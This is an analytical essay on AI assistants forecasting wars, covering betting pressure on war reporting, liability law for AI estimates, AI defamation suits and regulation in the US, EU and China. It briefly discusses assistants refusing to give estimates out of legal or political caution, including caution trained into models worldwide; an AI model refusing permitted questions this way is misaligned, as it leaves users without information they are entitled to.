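Betting on wars gives people a reason to interfere with the reports that settle the bets. Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) reports that Polymarket had nearly 100 active contracts on the war in Ukraine by mid-November 2025, with almost $100 million at stake. One was a bet on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month, and its payout depended on a map from the Institute for the Study of War.

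404 Media reported in *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* that a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) briefly showed a Russian advance that had not happened. The advance disappeared from the map after a Polymarket contract paid out. ISW's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) admitted an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November and apologized, but did not mention betting.

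Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reported that $1.3 million was staked on the Polymarket contract and that the institute had removed a researcher's name from its website. An unnamed source said the researcher had been fired. The institute did not confirm a dismissal or an investigation, so the motive for the map edit remains unproven. The institute told 404 Media that it strongly objects to people using its maps to settle bets.

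Bettors applied much more direct pressure in Israel. On 10 March 2026, during the Iran war, the Times of Israel's military correspondent Emanuel Fabian reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh, hurting nobody. A Polymarket contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day excluded intercepted missiles, so people who had bet "no" needed him to write that only debris had fallen. Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, reports that strangers asked him to correct the story, someone circulated a forged email in which he agreed to, and another journalist was offered a share of the winnings by an acquaintance for persuading him. One man wrote that if Fabian made his group lose $900,000, they would spend at least as much "to finish you".

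Fabian left his report unchanged and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts behind them. The Washington Post reviewed the messages, and its article, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), supports Fabian's account but differs on the sums. Fabian wrote that people had wagered more than $14 million on that day's strike, while the Post counted about $200,000 at the end of the day and another $7 million during the dispute that followed. Fabian told the Post that he had considered giving in because the detail hardly mattered to anyone else.

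The bets created pressure to falsify reports of the war rather than to change the fighting. An assistant's estimate has an advantage over a market price because it creates no such pressure unless money depends on it. But assistants read the same maps and news reports that bettors have a reason to falsify. If Fabian had changed his story, an assistant searching for news of the strike could have repeated the error and used it in its next forecast.

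### A private reply and a headline figure

The election experiments and betting cases are only indirect evidence of what an AI's forecast of a war could do, because none of them involved such a forecast. Its effect would depend heavily on who saw it. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. A reply to one user is close to a private prediction, unless that user is in a position to influence events, as the head of an insurance company or a defense ministry might be.

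Millions of similar replies are harder to classify. Suppose that together they affect behavior a tenth as much as a headline figure would. In the earlier example, each point in the forecast then lowers the chance of an invasion by 0.05 points instead of 0.5. Telling users 10% makes the true chance 9.5%, and that half-point error is trivial compared with the forecast's other uncertainties. The effect would be larger if the assistant's estimate jumped overnight and many users reacted at once.

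Users can also make a private reply public. The Jerusalem Post did so when it published the dates on which four assistants expected an attack on Iran. A company can't prevent this, but it can avoid adding to the effect by not publishing a page of its AI's latest odds of war. Polymarket and Metaculus already publish odds, so another figure matters only to the extent that it changes what people believe.

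A company that avoids publicizing a good estimate also withholds a warning that might have prompted preparations. If it published the warning and no war followed, the warning would look like a false alarm and get a poor Brier score, even if it had helped prevent one. For ordinary forecasts, a company could answer users privately and publish its record after each deadline has passed, when the numbers can no longer affect the event.

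## Legal liability for a published estimate

Suppose a manufacturer asks an assistant how likely China is to invade Taiwan by the end of 2027, gets the answer "about 5%" and keeps its $200 million factory on the island. China then invades, and shelling destroys the factory. In the United States, the manufacturer would probably sue the AI company for negligent misrepresentation. This claim lets people recover money they lost because a business carelessly gave them false information to guide a transaction. The manufacturer would have to show that the AI company owed it a duty of care, that the estimate was false and careless, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so caused the loss.

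### What the factory owner would have to prove

American courts usually limit the duty of care to the people a speaker meant to guide, because otherwise one mistake could make a business liable to everyone who heard it. An accountant who audits a firm for a particular lender owes care to that lender, but generally not to every investor who later reads the audit. An estimate on a public web page would therefore create little risk of liability. A chat is harder to classify, because a factory owner may have described the factory and received a reply written for that situation, though nobody at the AI company knew about it.

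If an assistant puts the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 5% and China then invades, the invasion does not make the estimate false. Courts often reject misrepresentation claims about predictions, with exceptions for speakers who don't believe their own forecast or who misstate the facts behind it. Someone who relied on the estimate would have a much stronger case if the assistant had also said that China had moved no troops to the coast when news outlets had reported that it had.

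The invasion is still some evidence that the estimate was too low. Suppose a court thought beforehand that the right figure was equally likely to be 5% or 15%. An invasion is three times as likely under the second figure, so by Bayes' theorem the chance that 15% was right rises to 75%. That would not settle the claim, even though civil claims generally need only be more likely than not. If a perfectly calibrated assistant gives 5% to 1,000 unrelated events, about 50 will happen, and only people harmed by those 50 have a reason to sue. An estimate can also be too low without being careless, so the owner would have to show that the company's method fell short of what competent forecasters do. AI forecasts of war have no accepted standard, so the obvious comparison would be public forecasts. With Polymarket at 13% and Metaculus at 10%, an answer of 0.1% would be hard to defend, but 5% would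 not.

The company would cite its terms of use to argue that the user should not have relied on the estimate. OpenAI, for example, tells users in its terms not to treat output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. People do give AI advice considerable weight, but a court would ask whether it was reasonable to stake $200 million on one chat reply.

Whether the estimate caused the loss depends on how likely an invasion had to be for the owner to move the factory. If moving the $200 million factory would have cost $20 million and saved all of it, moving was worthwhile at any probability above 10%. If a careful estimate would have been 8%, the owner would have stayed anyway, so the careless estimate of 5% made no difference. The owner has a case only if a careful estimate would have been above 10%, and would need records showing that the owner's company made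 decisions this way. The AI company might also argue that China destroyed the factory, not the estimate, but that argument is weaker because the owner had asked about exactly that risk.

### A mushroom guide and an investment newsletter

In the best-known American case on errors in published books, two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to identify wild mushrooms in 1988, ate a deadly species and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher and lost. According to Lexplug's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court held in 1991 that a book's informational content is not a "product" under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. The court also held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes.

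In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, the Ninth Circuit held that Putnam wasn't liable for errors in a mushroom guide it had neither written nor edited. An AI company has a weaker defense because its own model produces the estimate. The court also distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as instruments, and suggested that software might be a product too if it fails to produce its intended result. A chat about Taiwan's politics resembles the book, while a dedicated forecasting mode that returns a percentage looks more like an instrument. Even then, if an event happens after a 5% forecast, that doesn't show that the software failed.

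Investment law distinguishes general from personal advice. Christopher Lowe kept publishing investment newsletters after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked his firm's registration as an investment adviser because of his criminal convictions. The SEC tried to stop him, and in 1985 the Supreme Court ruled in his favor. Justice Stevens wrote in *Lowe v. SEC* that the law on investment advisers was meant for those who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". Three justices agreed with the result but would have relied on free speech grounds, which the majority avoided.

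An assistant that gives every user the same 5% estimate resembles a newsletter, while one that reads a user's portfolio and recommends selling Taiwanese chip shares is much closer to an adviser. The factory owner could not use this law, because it concerns securities, but it gives companies a reason to keep forecasts separate from recommendations to trade.

### When the reasons are false

An estimate such as "a 5% chance of invasion" is not defamatory, because defamation requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or business, and governments cannot sue for it in the United States. The explanation given with the estimate is more likely to create liability. If an assistant mentioned the anti-corruption campaign in China's armed forces and falsely called a general or supplier corrupt, that person or firm could sue over the accusation, whether or not the forecast was accurate.

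The first major American ruling on defamation by an AI chatbot favored the AI company. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the claim was invented. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected Walters's suit for three reasons. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as fact. It also held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, since a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

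The factory owner believed the answer and lost a factory, so the owner's case differs from Walters's on the last point and perhaps on the first. Goldman thinks Walters's case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that disclaimers may carry less weight as people come to trust AI more.

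Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI argued more broadly that its outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really be factual assertions. This argument confuses how a model chooses its words with what the words mean. "Walters embezzled money" is a factual claim however the model produced it. A forecast such as "I'd put the chance at 5%" is openly a judgment, so it has a better claim to protection as opinion than the statement about Walters did.

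A Delaware judge was less receptive to disclaimers in July 2026 and refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools falsely linked him to sexual assault and other crimes, and kept doing so after he notified the company. The judge would not consider Google's disclaimers before there was evidence of which users had seen them, and noted that the Georgia court had ruled only after the parties had gathered evidence. The decision does not establish that Google did anything wrong, but it suggests that a company takes a greater risk if it ignores specific complaints, such as one that its assistant keeps accusing the same general of wrongdoing.

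Businesses are also suing over lost sales. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says customers canceled contracts after Google's AI Overview, the AI summary above its search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the firm. The company is seeking more than $100 million, and a federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Its claim is easier to prove than one over a forecast of war would be, because it concerns a checkable statement about the firm.

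### Whether US law shields AI output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most liability for information that someone else provides. If a user posts a false rumor on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook's owner, Meta. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, says it does not cover chatbots, and *Can AI Libel You?*, by the legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer, argues that it does not protect AI-generated content. Reason calls the law's application to generative AI "hotly debated". Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss Starbuck's case.

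The main ruling of 2026 came in March, in a suit by investors who had fallen for fraudulent ads on Facebook. A California federal court refused to apply Section 230 at that stage of the case because Meta's AI tools had allegedly written some of the false text. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says the decision can be read to mean that the law protects text a model copies word for word but not new text it writes. The investors still lost in June, because federal securities law barred their state-law claims.

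On that reading, OpenAI has a reasonable argument for immunity if ChatGPT accurately repeats Polymarket's 13%, because the number comes from Polymarket's traders. The argument is much weaker if ChatGPT gives 8% as its own estimate. But other courts could disagree. A lawyer told Fortune (2025) that courts tend to extend Section 230 as far as they can, and a bill to deny AI companies its protection stalled in the Senate. Even a company entitled to immunity may have to wait for it, because an appeals court ruled in August that companies in its region cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies them immunity (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*).

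Free speech protection is also unsettled. The First Amendment strongly protects a human analyst's published forecast of a war, but it is less clear whether a model's output counts as its developer's speech. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* raises the possibility that output mixing selected material with newly generated text could lose both kinds of protection. In a 2025 case about a teenager harmed by conversations with a chatbot, a Florida federal court found it plausible that the developer owed a duty of care and postponed deciding on the publisher defenses, according to Quinn Emanuel. Physical harm to a child is a much stronger basis for such a duty than a business loss. Still, a law banning AI forecasts of war would face a serious constitutional challenge even if the model had no speech rights, because users have a right to receive information.

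German law has no equivalent of Section 230. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a Munich court had barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews because it considered the summaries Google's own content.

### Reassurance before an earthquake

In early 2009 a long series of small tremors shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. On 31 March six scientists and a senior civil protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, met there to assess the danger. In a television interview before the meeting, De Bernardinis said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested that people relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Many residents usually left their homes after tremors, and relatives said some victims had stayed indoors because of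 the reassurance.

In October 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. Prosecutors had accused them of assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete and misleading information, not of failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody could have done. In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

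Only the man who had said "no danger" had his conviction upheld. A large earthquake was improbable even during the tremors, so a scientist who gave a low probability and added that many old houses would not withstand a strong earthquake would not have misled anyone. Similarly, for Taiwan, "about 5%" is safer than "there won't be a war", and probably safer than "unlikely", which a frightened family could take to mean that they can stay.

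Warnings can also bring legal trouble. Shortly before the earthquake, the authorities reported a technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, to the police for spreading panic because he had been warning of a large one. But reassurance tends to carry the greater legal risk, because the people it harms are easy to identify and may be dead, while a false alarm does a little harm to each of many people. A company that worried only about lawsuits would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

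The Italian case is a poor guide to what an AI company would face in court. The defendants faced criminal charges, and they were public advisers with an official duty to assess a risk to life. A company whose AI answers a question about Taiwan has no such official duty.

### The EU's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, people in the European Union can claim compensation for harm from defective software, including AI systems, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. This applies only to products placed on the market after 8 December, according to the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Member states must pass national laws to put the directive into effect, and some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

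The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does not cover purely financial loss. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The table shows how these limits apply to people who relied on an assistant's 5% estimate.

| Loss after an invasion | Does the directive cover this kind of loss? |
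|---|---|
| A company's factory | No, because the owner is not an individual and the property is purely professional |
| A fall in an individual's Taiwanese shares | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An individual's home in Taipei | Yes, as damage to property |
| An individual's injury in an attack | Yes, including income lost because of the injury |

The last two claimants would still have to show that the assistant was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. They would also face the directive's statement that information is not a product. An AI system is a product, but its estimate of the chance of war looks a lot like information, and courts will have to decide where to draw the line. Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives a chatbot that leads a user to self-harm as an example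 of covered harm, so a chatbot's output is not always exempt.

A company's terms of use cannot limit or exclude its liability under the directive. Warnings can still matter, because courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product when they judge whether it was defective.

The factory owner could still sue under a country's ordinary contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law, and center-right members replied that the EU's existing AI Act was enough.

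### Taiwan under Chinese content law

In mainland China, an answer about Taiwan can break the law whether or not anyone loses money. The country's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites separatism or undermines national unity, and make the provider responsible for what its model generates. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. A related technical standard calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

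The measures do not mention probabilities. An estimate of how likely China is to use force against Taiwan by a certain date does not advocate independence, but officials could object to the word "invasion", and a high estimate could contradict Beijing's statements that it wants peaceful unification. A provider that could lose its license has little reason to test how officials would react, so its safest course is to refuse to give an estimate or to repeat the government's position.

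OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their assistants in mainland China, so these rules mainly affect Chinese products such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The rules may also affect users elsewhere, because developers may train the same caution into models they release worldwide.

### Bets on war

US law restricts contracts that pay out on wars, which is different from restricting forecasts of them. The Commodity Exchange Act lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) block contracts on war, terrorism and assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed rules to curb bets on war and terrorism, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Looks to Curb War-Related Prediction Market Bets* (2026). In *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, Shaw (2026) accuses the regulators of misapplying the act in the industry's favor.

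These limits do not apply to an assistant that puts the chance of an invasion at 5%, because it is not selling a contract. But they could leave assistants with fewer market prices to report. If regulated American exchanges can't list a contract on Taiwan, an assistant that avoids giving its own estimate has to rely on offshore markets, play-money sites and unpaid forecasters.

### Silence, a disclaimer or neither

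None of these American cases concerned a forecast of a war, so any assessment of the legal risk depends on analogies, which mostly favor the AI company. The factory owner would struggle at every step, the law on investment advice does not apply to factories, and the EU directive excludes the owner's loss. Winning would still cost the company money, as Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms defending OpenAI against Walters, who had suffered no damage. But AI companies already accept that cost when their assistants answer questions about medicines and contracts, where a mistake can do more direct harm and is easier to prove. Legal risk is therefore a weak reason to refuse forecasts of war in particular.

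Legal liability is a better reason to add a caveat to an estimate than to withhold it. A general warning that AI can make mistakes helped OpenAI in a Georgia defamation case. A caveat about the particular forecast, such as how old its information is, would probably protect a company better, because a plaintiff would find it harder to argue that the reply had hidden the estimate's weakness.

Reputational risk is larger than legal risk and doesn't depend on a court ruling. If an assistant gave a 5% chance of China invading Taiwan and China then invaded, newspapers would print the number, and few readers would care that events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. Anthropic's rules allow Claude to consider harm to the company's reputation. But a company can reduce this risk and still let its assistant give estimates. It can publish the assistant's full record, so that readers see one bad outcome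 beside hundreds of other forecasts, and train the assistant never to say there is nothing to worry about.

Governments can also punish a company without suing it, by canceling contracts, blocking a service or criticizing the company in public. This political risk could be the most serious of the three for a company that sells to the Pentagon or depends on Taiwanese chips. Yet a company that withheld estimates for this reason would let the most easily offended government decide what users everywhere could learn about the danger of war. The company may have to obey a country's law or stay out of that country's market, but that does not justify withholding estimates elsewhere. If a law prevents the assistant from answering, it should say so if it can.
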